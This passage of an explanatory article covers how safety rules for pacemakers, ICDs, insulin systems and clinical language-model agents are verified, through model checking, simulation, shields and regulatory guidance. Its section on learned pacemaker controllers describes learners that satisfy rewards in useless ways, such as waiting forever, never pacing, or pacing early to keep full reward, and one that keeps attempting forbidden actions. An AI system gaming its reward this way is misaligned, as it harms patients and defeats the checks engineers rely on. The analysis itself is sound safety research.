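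The proof also assumes that the pacemaker program always responds. As published, the algorithm calls the program and waits for its output before deciding whether to add a pulse. If the program hangs, the enforcer hangs too, and the patient gets no pulse even though a rule sets a deadline for one. Engineers could prevent this with a watchdog timer, an independent clock that triggers a fallback when the program stops responding, or with enforcement hardware that keeps its own time. Either would still need power, and if the enforcer shared a battery with the pacemaker, a drop in voltage like those in the Accolade devices could disable both.

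## Whether following the rules keeps the patient safe

A device can pass every check described so far and still harm its patient. The argument's last premise is that obeying the rules keeps the patient safe, and whether that is true depends on the body as much as on the device. The implant and the body respond to each other, so together they can produce a pattern that neither would produce alone.

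### A loop through the pacemaker and the heart

The clearest example involves dual-chamber pacemakers, which have one lead in an atrium and one in a ventricle. The signal for a normal heartbeat starts in the atria and reaches the ventricles through the atrioventricular (AV) node, a patch of tissue that briefly delays it. If the node stops conducting, the pacemaker takes over by pacing the ventricle shortly after each atrial beat. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (2012), Jiang, Pajic and colleagues reduced such a device to five timers with typical clinical values. In the table, an "event" is a natural beat or a pacemaker pulse.

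| Timer | Value (ms) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 1,000 | Allow no longer gap between ventricular events |
| AV delay | 150 | Pace the ventricle if no ventricular beat follows an atrial event within this time |
| Upper rate | 400 | Never pace the ventricle sooner than this after a ventricular event |
| Atrial refractory period | 100 | Do not respond to atrial signals this soon after a ventricular event |
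| Ventricular refractory period | 150 | Ignore ventricular signals this soon after a ventricular event |

In some patients, the signal can also travel backwards, from the ventricles to the atria. Suppose this takes 200 ms, and the ventricles produce a single early beat of their own, which is usually harmless.

| Time (ms) | In the heart | What the pacemaker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early ventricular beat | Restarts its ventricular timers |
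| 200 | The signal reaches the atria backwards | Counts an atrial beat and starts the AV delay |
| 350 | Nothing | Holds its pulse, because of the upper-rate rule |
| 400 | The ventricles beat in response to the pulse | Paces the ventricle |
| 600 | The signal reaches the atria backwards again | Counts another atrial beat |
| 800 | The ventricles beat in response to the pulse | Paces the ventricle again |

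The cycle repeats every 400 ms, so the heart beats 150 times a minute even if the patient is sitting still. Cardiologists call this endless-loop tachycardia. It is the best-known form of pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that the pacemaker helps to sustain. The pacemaker follows all five rules throughout. Testing it with a recorded heart signal would not reveal the problem, because a recording does not react to the pacemaker's pulses.

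The length of each cycle is

max(backward conduction time + AV delay, upper-rate interval).

Slow backward conduction therefore produces a slower loop, which turns out to be harder for pacemakers to recognise.

Many patients have the backward conduction that a loop requires. *Device‐Specific Responses to Pacemaker‐Mediated Arrhythmia in Patients With Prolonged Ventriculoatrial Conduction* (Tsunomori, Imamura and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of about 80% of patients whose natural pacemaker is faulty and 35% of those whose AV node blocks signals. Even a node that blocks every forward signal can let some through backwards. These estimates include all patients who could develop a loop, whether or not they do.

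### Checking the pacemaker and the heart together

Jiang and colleagues checked the five timers in UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks. They connected the pacemaker to a simple heart model with one source of beats for the atria and another for the ventricles. Each source could produce its next beat at any time between a minimum and maximum wait. With no limits on the wait, the two sources could produce every possible timing of signals, including many that no real heart would produce.

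They first checked that ventricular events were never more than 1,000 ms apart and that the device never paced the ventricle within 400 ms of a ventricular event. Both properties held in every run, but the endless loop also satisfies them, so this result could not rule it out.

To look for the loop, they restricted both sources to beats more than 400 ms apart, as in a healthy heart. They then used UPPAAL to search for a run in which ventricular pulses and atrial beats alternated forever at the upper rate limit. UPPAAL found none, because the heart model had no path from the ventricles to the atria, so a ventricular pulse could not cause an atrial beat. When they added such a path and left the pacemaker's rules unchanged, UPPAAL found the loop.

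They then tested a corrective algorithm based on Boston Scientific's. The company's version detects ventricular pacing at the upper rate limit with an atrial beat after each pulse. If the time between the pulse and the beat stays within 32 ms of its first value for 16 cycles, the device lengthens the atrial refractory period to 500 ms for one cycle. The next backward signal falls within this period, so the device does not respond to it and the loop ends.

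UPPAAL cannot store earlier clock readings for comparison, so Jiang and colleagues used a simplified version that counts eight cycles in which the conduction time falls within a fixed range. With this version, UPPAAL no longer found an endless loop, and the two basic properties still held.

This result covers only the range of backward conduction times in the heart model. *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, a longer paper from the same group (Jiang, Pajic and colleagues), gives that range as 150 to 200 ms. In two groups of patients that Tsunomori and colleagues cite, backward conduction took 235 and 258 ms on average. At 258 ms, the 2012 settings would produce a cycle of 408 ms, just slower than the upper rate limit. UPPAAL was searching for loops at the limit, so this one would not have counted even if the heart model had allowed it.

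### A second algorithm that broke a basic rule

A dual-chamber pacemaker can also drive the ventricles too fast when the atria beat too fast on their own. The AV node normally filters out many of the fast beats, but the pacemaker can bypass the node. Manufacturers therefore add a mode switch. In the version that Jiang and colleagues modelled, the device counts atrial intervals shorter than 350 ms, confirms the fast rhythm over eight ventricular events, and then stops following the atria.

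UPPAAL had verified the lower-rate property, but adding the mode switch broke it. When the device switched back, a different timer took over, and the next ventricular pulse could come up to 150 ms late. That could stretch the gap between beats to 1,150 ms, or 52 beats a minute instead of 60, which few patients would notice.

The pacemaker could also fail to switch. It cannot detect atrial signals for the first 50 ms after a ventricular event. If the atria beat every 200 ms and one beat falls in that window, the device measures a single interval of 400 ms and counts it as slow. Enough missed beats can keep the count from reaching its target.

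Jiang and colleagues caution that they found these faults in a model they built from published descriptions. They did not have the company's software, so the real pacemakers may behave differently.

### Choosing how much of the heart to model

The longer paper also extended the check from one set of values to all 8,000 combinations of pacemaker settings, and arranged five heart models in a chain. The most detailed model represents patches of tissue, and the simplest is the pair of random sources. Each simpler model allows everything the more detailed one before it allows. A rule that holds in a simple model therefore holds in the more detailed ones, but a failure in a simple model, like those AJPF finds, may be unrealistic. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) advises checking such failures against a more concrete model.

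Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two basic properties also hold for the real heart. This is plausible for the timing of signals, since the random sources exclude no timing. But the properties, like the rules of the two-rule pacemaker, would hold even if the patient's heart did not respond to any pulse.

Checking an ICD requires a richer heart model because the device analyses the shape of the heart's electrical signal as well as its timing. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) explains that simple clock-based models cannot produce these shapes, while models that solve equations for the whole heart are too complex to verify formally. As a compromise, it models the heart as a grid of simple cells that excite their neighbours, and it limits the length of each run.

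*SimICD* (Lydon, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives up exhaustive checking for a more detailed simulation. It connects a virtual ICD, based on Boston Scientific's manuals, to a simulation of electrical waves in the ventricles, which responds when the ICD delivers bursts of pacing. Earlier virtual tests checked only whether the device diagnosed a signal correctly, so they could not show whether the treatment worked.

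The four virtual patients all derive from a single model of the ventricles. One has no abnormal rhythm and two have idealised scars. The model has no atria, so it cannot reproduce the atrial flutter that led to wrong shocks in the patient described earlier. The heart's natural pacemaker also keeps firing 75 times a minute during every simulated episode, so a healthy rhythm resumes as soon as treatment succeeds, whereas a real heart may pause or start beating too slowly. SimICD is useful for comparing settings on particular episodes, but four related hearts cannot be used to estimate how often a setting would fail among patients.

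### Anti-loop rules in marketed pacemakers

Tsunomori and colleagues took another approach, connecting five marketed pacemakers to a simulated heart with backward conduction times of 450 and 550 ms. They set the AV delay to 140 ms and the maximum tracking rate, the fastest rate at which the device follows the atria, to 130 beats a minute.

| Manufacturer | What the anti-loop rule requires | Result at 450 ms | Result at 550 ms |
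|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | A rate above a programmable limit of at least 90 a minute | Stopped with the limit at 95 or below | Stopped only with a shorter AV delay |
| Biotronik | A conduction time within a programmable limit of at most 500 ms | Stopped with the limit at 500 ms | Not detected |
| Boston Scientific | Pacing at the maximum tracking rate | Detected only with that rate lowered to 95 | Detected with that rate lowered to 80, but not stopped |
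| Medtronic | A conduction time below 400 ms | Not detected | Not detected |
| MicroPort | A conduction time of at most 470 ms | Stopped | Not detected |

The cycle length formula explains several of these results. Abbott's device measured the 450 ms conduction time as 468 ms. Adding the 140 ms AV delay gives a cycle of about 608 ms, or just under 100 beats a minute. Boston Scientific's rule applies only when the device paces at the maximum tracking rate, which was 130 beats a minute, so it misses this slower loop. When conduction takes 550 ms, the backward signal arrives after even the 500 ms refractory period has ended.

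Such slow conduction may be rare, though Tsunomori and colleagues note that nobody knows how common it is. They chose the two conduction times because the longest in an earlier group of patients was 440 ms and a case report described one of 520 ms. They also note that a simulator may not reproduce everything in a living patient.

A pacemaker can also fail to detect a loop when the conduction time is more ordinary. *Mapping and Ablation of Retrograde Conduction During a Nearly Incessant Pacemaker-mediated Tachycardia* (Ducceschi, Maddaluno and colleagues, 2019) describes a 60-year-old man with a Boston Scientific pacemaker who came to hospital with a heart rate of about 135 beats per minute. He had had many such episodes, some lasting hours, and the strain was causing his heart to fail. His conduction time was only 270 to 280 ms. The pacemaker had recorded no loop because his doctors had set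 the maximum tracking rate to 160 to suit his heart rate during exercise. When they lowered it to 100, the device detected the loop and stopped it after 16 paced beats.

A longer atrial refractory period would have prevented the loop but would also have made the pacemaker miss natural atrial beats during exercise. Ducceschi and colleagues recommend a period 50 ms longer than the conduction time, or about 330 ms for this man. With an AV delay of 160 ms, the pacemaker could then follow his atria only up to about 122 beats a minute, but his natural rate on exertion exceeded 150. The doctors instead destroyed the tissue that carried the backward signal, and the loop had not returned a year later.

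Clinicians can also stop the pacemaker from following the atria, which breaks the loop whatever the conduction time. In Abbott's device, this led to a different repeating fault. The pacemaker paced the atrium too soon after a backward signal, while the muscle was still recovering, so the pulse had no effect. By the time the ventricular pulse sent another backward signal, the atrium had recovered enough to respond, and the sequence began again.

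### Proofs for insulin control

The artificial pancreas has a similar loop. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers insulin. The systems discussed here use a pump worn outside the body, so they provide indirect evidence about implanted pumps. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove that their controller keeps glucose within a chosen range under stated conditions. Their model of the body has three equations, the first of which is

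d*G*/d*t* = −*S*·*G* − *X*·(*G* + *G*_b) + *D*.

Here *G* is the difference between the patient's glucose and its baseline *G*_b, *S* is the rate at which glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin, *X* is the action of insulin, and *D* is glucose arriving from a meal. The proof holds only if the patient's parameters stay within known ranges, *D* and the error in the controller's estimates are bounded, and glucose starts within the safe range. The controller does not need the exact parameters.

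Six inequalities then have to hold. One covers the lower limit, where the controller stops insulin delivery but the insulin already in the body keeps working. Glucose must recover naturally faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. If the baseline is 120 mg/dL, the lower limit is 70 and *S* is 0.028 a minute (the population average that Singh and colleagues use), recovery adds 0.028 × 50 = 1.4 mg/dL a minute. The remaining insulin action must then be less than 1.4/70 = 0.02 a minute. In a patient with half that recovery rate, it must be less than 0.01. If *S* were zero, no controller setting would satisfy the inequality.

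The proof also assumes that *D* is never negative. Exercise can lower glucose, so the theorem covers it only if the permitted parameter ranges account for that effect.

The limit on estimation error is probably the weakest assumption. Singh and colleagues set it at three standard deviations of a statistical filter's estimate. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% would exceed the limit. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so the assumption would fail about 0.8 times a day on average for each estimated quantity. A brief failure may not endanger the patient, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety when one happens. Singh and colleagues also tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables, which can provide evidence where the three equations are too simple.

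The patient's behaviour is also part of the control loop. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) notes that control algorithms often rely on manual steps, such as taking extra insulin for a meal. A model of glucose alone cannot represent a patient who takes the extra insulin and then skips the meal.

### Covering more patients and more faults

A proof over a model of the body covers every run of the model, even if there are infinitely many, but only for the patients and faults the model can represent. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, argue that formal verification closes the gap left by testing, which covers only the failures someone thought of. The paper comes from companies with an interest in the method. Its claim is fair for the device's code but not for the body, because a heart model can include backward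 conduction only if someone thinks of it.

Some faults are in neither the heart nor the software. *Arrhythmia Following Pulse Generator Change* describes a 32-year-old who developed palpitations after surgeons replaced a pacemaker's generator and plugged its two leads into the wrong sockets. The device's "ventricular" pulses would then have stimulated the atrium, and the resulting beat would have travelled forwards to the ventricle, where the device registered it as atrial. This can create a loop even in a heart with no backward conduction. Leads also wear out. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* (Crea, Cocuzza and colleagues, 2025) reports a cumulative lead failure rate of 6.5% at 5 years and 16.4% at 10 years, so a model that assumes perfect leads omits a fairly common problem.

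The simplest way to cover more patients is to replace each fixed number in the model with a range. Widening the conduction time from 150–200 ms to 110–440 ms would cover all the patients in the two groups that Tsunomori and colleagues cite. Wider ranges make the analysis harder, and the rules may no longer pass it.

Ranges treat every combination of values as equally relevant, including some that no patient has. A simulated patient group instead takes its combinations from data on real people, so its quality depends on who those people were. *A Model-Based Approach to Support Validation of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silva, Almeida and colleagues, 2015) models diabetic patients using the records of 2,245 people in intensive care, whose glucose values ranged from 47 to 188 mg/dL. The model may suit a hospital ward, but those records provide little evidence about someone at home with a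 glucose level of 300 mg/dL.

Engineers can estimate how often a rule fails by running a simulated group of patients many times, a method called statistical model checking. Grobelna, Gajewski and Karatkevich (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Applications of Uppaal*, distinguish it from exhaustive model checking. In *SENTIL* (2026), a statistical model checker checked an insulin system on the UVA/Padova simulator, which varies the patients, their meal times and their errors in counting carbohydrates. Checking a 24-hour period took 4.3 minutes.

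Suppose that 3,000 independent runs produce no failure. If the true chance of failure per run is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The largest *p* that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but these runs alone are not enough to establish that.

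A bound of 1 in 1,000 can be too weak for an implant. If each run simulates one day, a device that failed at that rate would have a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year (1 − 0.999^365). Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 days came from 300 virtual patients with ten days each, and some patients were certain to fail because of their physiology, the sample size would be 300 and the bound would be about 1 in 100 patients. Either bound applies only to the simulated population. For example, a simulator that doesn't model backward conduction could run a pacemaker three million times without producing an endless loop.

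Clinical trials test devices in real patients, so they include physiology that a modeller might leave out. They can also measure outcomes that device rules don't cover, as MADIT-RIT did when it compared deaths under different ICD settings. But the rule of three applies to trials too, so if a particular failure never occurs in a trial of 300 patients, its true rate could still be 1 in 100. Trials also often exclude the unusual patients in whom a rule is most likely to fail. Engineers can better test rare combinations they already know about in simulation, and use trials to find common effects that nobody has modelled.

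### What regulators ask for

Regulators require manufacturers to manage these risks but largely let them choose the method. The main international standard, ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019), requires them to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. They also have to verify that each safety measure is in place and that it is effective. A proof that a pacemaker lengthens its refractory period after 16 cycles addresses whether the measure is in place, but the manufacturer still has to verify that it stops the loop in patients.

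IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and design to testing, maintenance and fault handling. It was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. A second edition has been in preparation, so manufacturers need to check which text applies to a new product. The standard sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to, with the strictest requirements where death or serious injury is possible. The classification assumes that the software will fail, so a proof or thousands of clean simulations cannot move pacing software into a lower class, although an independent safeguard outside the software sometimes can.

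Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there were no well-established standards for developing medical device software, although IEC 62304 had been published six years earlier. Their complaint is more convincing if it is about what the software should do, because IEC 62304 covers how a company develops software and does not specify how a pacemaker should behave.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes what a company should submit, including requirements, a risk assessment, test results and known faults. It recommends more detailed documentation for devices whose software failure could probably cause death or serious injury, which would include most of the implants discussed here. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies may propose another way to meet the law.

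A second FDA guidance from 2023 concerns the credibility of computational models. Like V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, it calls for more evidence when a decision relies more heavily on the model or when a mistake would have more serious consequences (*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, 2026). A heart model that helps engineers choose cases for bench tests would therefore need less evidence behind it than one that provides the only evidence for an anti-loop rule.

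*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* applies this reasoning to simulated patient groups. Its hypothetical example is a test of a pacemaker lead's durability in hearts whose shapes are sampled from a population. The FDA accepted some evidence of this kind in 2008, when it allowed companies to use an early version of the UVA/Padova simulator instead of animal trials for insulin controllers. Companies still had to test the controllers in people.

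None of these standards and guidance documents requires formal proof. A company can submit a proof as part of its verification evidence, but the proof has no special status under them and cannot replace testing of the finished device. If the proof includes a body model, the company would presumably also have to show that the model is credible for the patients who will receive the implant.

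## Rules around learned controllers and language-model agents

Engineers wrote the pacing and dosing programs described so far. Some researchers would instead let an implant learn part of its behaviour by trial and error, with fixed rules that exclude some actions and leave the learned component to choose among the rest. This makes two of the argument's six premises easier to satisfy, while the other four are as hard to satisfy as before, or harder.

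| Premise | What changes when a learned component chooses within the rules |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Harder: the component may do anything that no rule forbids |
| Meaning | Harder: engineers also have to write a reward or choose training examples, which can be wrong too |
| Recognition | No easier: the rules still depend on sensors, and sometimes on the learned component's own reading of a situation |
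| Scale | Easier: engineers analyse the rules instead of the learned component |
| Compliance | Easier: only the layer that applies the rules has to obey them |
| Sufficiency | Harder: every permitted sequence of actions has to be safe, including ones that no engineer would have programmed |

A trained neural network can contain millions of numbers, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them. If a small layer of rules controls what reaches the patient, engineers can analyse that layer thoroughly and treat the network as unpredictable.

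### How a shield works

A shield is a rule-based layer that blocks any action that would violate the stated safety property or make a later violation unavoidable. The runtime enforcers described earlier do a similar job for conventional programs. A shield can also work while the component is still learning, when dangerous actions are most likely.

*From Text to Life* (Komp, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, describes two places to put a shield. It can come before the learner and provide a list of permitted actions, or come after the learner and replace any forbidden action. In the second position, a learner that is rewarded for a forbidden action the shield replaced will keep choosing that action, because it appears to work.

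Engineers compute a shield by treating the device and its surroundings as opponents in a game. They turn the safety property into a state machine that shows when the property fails, and combine it with a model of everything the surroundings might do. A program marks each state where the property has failed. It then marks each state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state.

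A hypothetical pacemaker must never leave more than 1,000 ms between events (beats or pulses) and never pace within 250 ms after an event. It makes a decision every 250 ms and needs one of these steps to charge a capacitor before each pulse. To save the battery, a learned component decides whether to wait, charge or pace.

The first pass marks the states in which the gap has exceeded 1,000 ms. The second marks the state in which exactly 1,000 ms have passed and the capacitor is empty: the gap is still within the limit, but the device cannot deliver the pulse that is now due. The third pass finds nothing new, because a device with an empty capacitor at 750 ms can still charge in time. The shield then permits these actions:

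| Time since the last event (ms) | Capacitor empty | Capacitor charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait or charge | Wait |
| 250 | Wait or charge | Wait or pace |
| 500 | Wait or charge | Wait or pace |
| 750 | Charge | Wait or pace |
| 1,000 | The shield never lets this happen | Pace |

A guard that checked only whether an action immediately broke a rule would let the component wait at 750 ms with an empty capacitor, and the next pulse would come too late.

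The result depends on the model being accurate. If an ageing battery needed 500 ms to charge the capacitor, the shield would still let the component wait at the 500 ms mark, and the pulse would come at 1,250 ms. The formal definition allows for this by counting the game as won if the property holds or if the surroundings have departed from the model. The thesis appears to state the second condition backwards. Read literally, it would count every state that fits the model as won, so the shield would permit everything.

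The example's two rules also set no upper rate, so nothing in the table stops the component from charging and pacing every 250 ms, or 240 times a minute. A conventional pacemaker built to the same rules would not do this, because its programmer would have given it only one reason to pace.

### Turning pacemaker requirements into rewards

Komp translated a simplified version of Boston Scientific's 2007 pacemaker specification into Duration Calculus, a logic for statements about how long conditions last. The full logic is too expressive to turn into finite state machines, so he and his collaborators restricted how its formulas can measure time. He specified the dual-chamber pacemaker in 20 named formulas, which he traces back to 33 requirements in English.

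A single state machine for all 20 would have been too large, so Komp ran separate machines side by side on two hand-made scenarios, one for each of two complicated features. The first scenario went as intended. In the second, an early ventricular beat should have restarted a refractory period but did not. Komp reports the error and says that it will not affect his later experiment, which is plausible, but testing two scenarios does not prove that the machines are otherwise correct.

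In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that earn more. Komp turned the formulas for a single-chamber pacemaker into a reward machine, a state machine that calculates the reward from what has happened so far. Rules used this way influence what the program learns but do not block actions that break them.

The learner fully satisfied the specification when the longest permitted gap between beats was 6, 8, 10 or 14 time steps. With 16 steps, it still failed completely after 10 million training episodes, although a model checker showed that a perfect solution existed. At 60 beats a minute, dividing the one-second gap between beats into 16 equal steps makes each step 62.5 ms long, far coarser than the 8 ms tolerance Boston Scientific's specification sets for the lower rate limit.

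Learners can also satisfy a safety rule in useless ways. In a warm-up exercise, the program had to cross a slippery grid without falling into traps. With no limit on waiting, it waited forever when it was next to two traps. Likewise, a pacemaker rewarded only for never pacing too early could earn the most reward by not pacing at all.

For the dual-chamber pacemaker, Komp and his colleagues used a different type of learner and replaced the rule-based reward with a neural network. The network learned to grade pacing from 11,000 simulated runs, 5,000 correct and 6,000 with planted errors. Agents trained on its grades made no mistakes in a test of 2 million steps. The thesis equates this with 56 days, but that would make each step 2.4 seconds long, longer than a normal heartbeat, so the test probably covered much less time.

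A better reason for confidence is that Komp extracted the state machine from each agent and found that all of them had learned the same one, which was small enough for him to check by eye. He concedes that there is little use in training an agent to copy a controller that engineers can build directly from the formulas.

### A shielded pacemaker in simulation

His last experiment gives the learner a task the fixed rules do not already solve. In Mobitz II heart block, some signals from the atria fail to reach the ventricles, for instance every third one. A conventional dual-chamber pacemaker supplies the missing beat only when its AV delay runs out. In the simulation, natural ventricular beats came 5, 7 or 9 steps after the atrial beat, depending on the heart rate, but paced beats always came 15 steps after it. A patient with a fast heart rate may feel that irregularity.

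To make room for improvement, Komp relaxed the timing requirement so that a pulse could also come earlier in the AV delay. The learner only chooses when to pace, while the conventional program keeps running and paces at the end of the delay if nothing has happened by then. If a pulse would respect the upper and lower rate limits, the shield lets the learner choose whether to pace. Otherwise, it makes the learner wait. Komp wrote these conditions by hand instead of computing them from a game.

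The learner earned 5 points for pacing one step after a natural beat was due, and one point less for each further step of delay. In the reported run, natural beats came after 6 steps and the learner paced after 9. That is much closer to the natural rhythm than 15, but two steps later than the target of 7, so each pulse earned 3 points.

In a plotted stretch of about 115 steps, the shield also corrected four attempts to pace. The learner was therefore still trying forbidden actions, so removing the shield after training would have been unsafe.

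A learner could also pace unnecessarily while taking only permitted actions. The target depends on the most recent natural delay. If that delay lengthened from 7 steps to 9, a learner that paced exactly on target, at 8, would pace before every natural beat. The device would then never measure the new delay, and the learner would keep receiving full reward. Unnecessary ventricular pacing can weaken the heart over the years, so a real shield would probably need a rule that makes the device pause periodically to check for natural beats.

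The heart, the pacemaker and the learner were all software, although the thesis calls this a real-world demonstration. The heart conditions it lists leave out backward conduction, which allows a dual-chamber pacemaker to drive an endless loop. Komp expects a conventional program using a running average of recent beats to lag behind changes in heart rate, but he does not report testing one. If such a program did nearly as well, there would be little reason to put a learner in the device.

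A marketed implant based on this work is a long way off. Engineers would first have to get the learner and the shield to run within a pacemaker's power budget, then test them on the bench, in animals and in patients. The manufacturer would also need approval for a device whose behaviour keeps changing after implantation.

### Clinical rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent might read a patient's notes, recommend a drug and arrange follow-up over several visits. Such an agent is less like an implant than Komp's pacemaker is, but researchers have compared ways of checking the rules around these agents on a larger scale. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, a June 2026 preprint, introduces CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 clinical rule sets and state machines, each with a safety property. In 612 of them, some input or sequence of events violates the property.

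The preprint, by a team at Waymark, is not peer reviewed. Waymark provides services to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. All the items are synthetic. The team established the correct answers by trying every input or following every reachable state, without a solver. It then gave the same items to an SMT solver, a random tester that tried 1,000 inputs or event sequences per item, and two language models acting as judges.

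| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Violations wrongly called safe | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 0 | 3 ms |
| Random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 4 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as judge | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 s |

Random tests miss violations that occur only when many conditions coincide. If a violation requires 12 yes-or-no conditions to take particular values, one random input in 4,096 triggers it, and 1,000 random tests have about a 22% chance of finding it. Of the 43 misses, 27 were realistic cases that unfolded over several visits. In one, a faulty rule closed a patient's documented social need that nobody had addressed, but only after a particular series of events.

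Three physicians also reviewed 30 of the items. By majority vote, they found 16 of 20 violations. Random tests found 18, and the solver and the language-model judge each found all 20. The physicians and the random tests both did worst when many conditions had to coincide.

The team had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the other methods, but GPT-5.5 matched it. The two methods still differ in the evidence behind an answer of "safe". The solver's answer is a proof that covers every input, while the evidence for GPT-5.5's answer is its test record. GPT-5.5 never called a violation safe in 612 cases, so by the rule of three its rate of such errors on similar items is probably below about 0.5%. This estimate does not apply to other kinds of rule sets.

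A solver's answer also depends on the software around it. During the evaluation, the team found that its own verifier was reporting a timeout as "safe", and fixed the error.

The solver could check only properties of finite, explicit rules. The preprint places outside the provable layer any free text, the clinical correctness of the rules, and the match between the formal model and a working system. Applied to four of its examples, the division looks roughly like this:

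| Decision | What a solver can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Missing information never lowers the urgency | Whether the level of urgency is right for the patient |
| Prescribing | The rules never recommend two incompatible drugs together | Whether the medication list is up to date |
| Self-harm | A recorded warning sign always triggers an escalation | Whether a remark in a conversation is a warning sign |
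| Follow-up | A recorded need stays open until a suitable event closes it | Whether that event really met the need |

The self-harm rule also depends on the recognition premise. If a language model has to detect the warning sign and record it, the proof covers only the signs the model detects.

The team also encoded parts of three published guidelines, including one for babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. The 53 possible ages in days and five yes-or-no findings, such as a temperature above 38.5°C, make 53 × 32 = 1,696 cases. The solver proved that the rules never sent home a baby who was 21 days old or younger or had a danger sign. When the team deliberately left one blood count out of the rules, the solver found a case in which they would discharge a 22-day-old despite a high count. This is a useful check on the translation of a guideline into logic, although a computer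 could have tried all 1,696 cases. Real rule sets with doses and times are larger, and the team has not tested the method on a working clinical system.

### The FDA's discussion paper

US regulators are still asking what evidence they should require for medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, proposes rating the risk of each function on two axes. One is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is what the function does, with four positions described in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The last two examples in the table are invented.

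| Position on the activity axis | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for future heart disease |
| Directs an action | Strongly recommends emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Sets an insulin dose that a nurse can stop |
| Acts autonomously | Changes a pump's settings by itself |

The FDA's device centre sees testing every possible input as impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is therefore considering a competency assessment modelled on how clinicians train and qualify. A device would first take standardised tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in real or realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to a randomized trial, depending on the risk.

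Like an examination, such an assessment samples behaviour and proves nothing about the cases it leaves out. The device centre may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory specialist, doubts that it will, because it has been reluctant to do so in the past. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also objects that the paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should write the design requirements that determine what counts as a pass. Someone has to decide what correct behaviour is before an examiner can test for it, just as someone must before an engineer can write rules for a pump.

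The paper raises particular concerns about agents that carry out multi-step tasks with less human oversight, especially when they control another medical device. An agent that programmed an implanted pump would fall into this group. A small network that only chooses pacing times, like Komp's, is not generative AI, so the paper does not address it directly.

None of this is binding. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. It set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026. The law firm Covington (2026) expects that formal guidance could be several steps away, and a Mondaq article dated the day after the deadline reports no further step. The trade publication MedTech Dive notes that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

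### How much the rules can guarantee

Supporters of fixed rules can point to the 43 violations that random testing misclassified as safe. They can also argue that a proof lasts longer than a test result. If a manufacturer builds on another company's language model, that company may change the model, and earlier test scores may no longer apply, but a proof about a separate rule layer remains valid as long as the layer's inputs still mean the same thing.

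Critics can accept all of this and reply that the guarantee covers only what engineers can write as a checkable condition. Suppose a language-model agent sends insulin doses to a pump, and a rule layer checks each dose first. One unit covers 10 g of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The rules forbid more than 6 units at once and any dose when glucose is below 90 mg/dL.

A patient with a glucose level of 120 mg/dL tells the agent that she is about to eat her usual pasta. The agent estimates 60 g of carbohydrate and orders 6 units of insulin, which both rules permit. If the meal contains only 20 g, she receives 4 units too many, enough to lower her glucose by 200 mg/dL. A fall of more than 50 would take her below 70, where low glucose starts to become dangerous.

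A stricter rule could protect her even if she ate nothing. It would limit the dose to

(glucose − 70) / 50 = (120 − 70) / 50 = 1 unit.

Engineers could prove that the layer enforces this limit, but 1 unit covers only 10 g of carbohydrate, so the pump would be nearly useless at meals. They could instead allow a larger dose once the patient has confirmed the amount of carbohydrate. The solver could then prove that the pump never gives a larger dose without this confirmation, but it could not prove that the confirmed amount is correct.

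The objection is weaker for a pacemaker. Much of the danger comes from pulses that arrive too early, too late or too often, and a shield can check for all three as long as the device senses the heart correctly. The insulin agent's dangerous mistake is misestimating the meal, which happens before the rule layer has anything to check.
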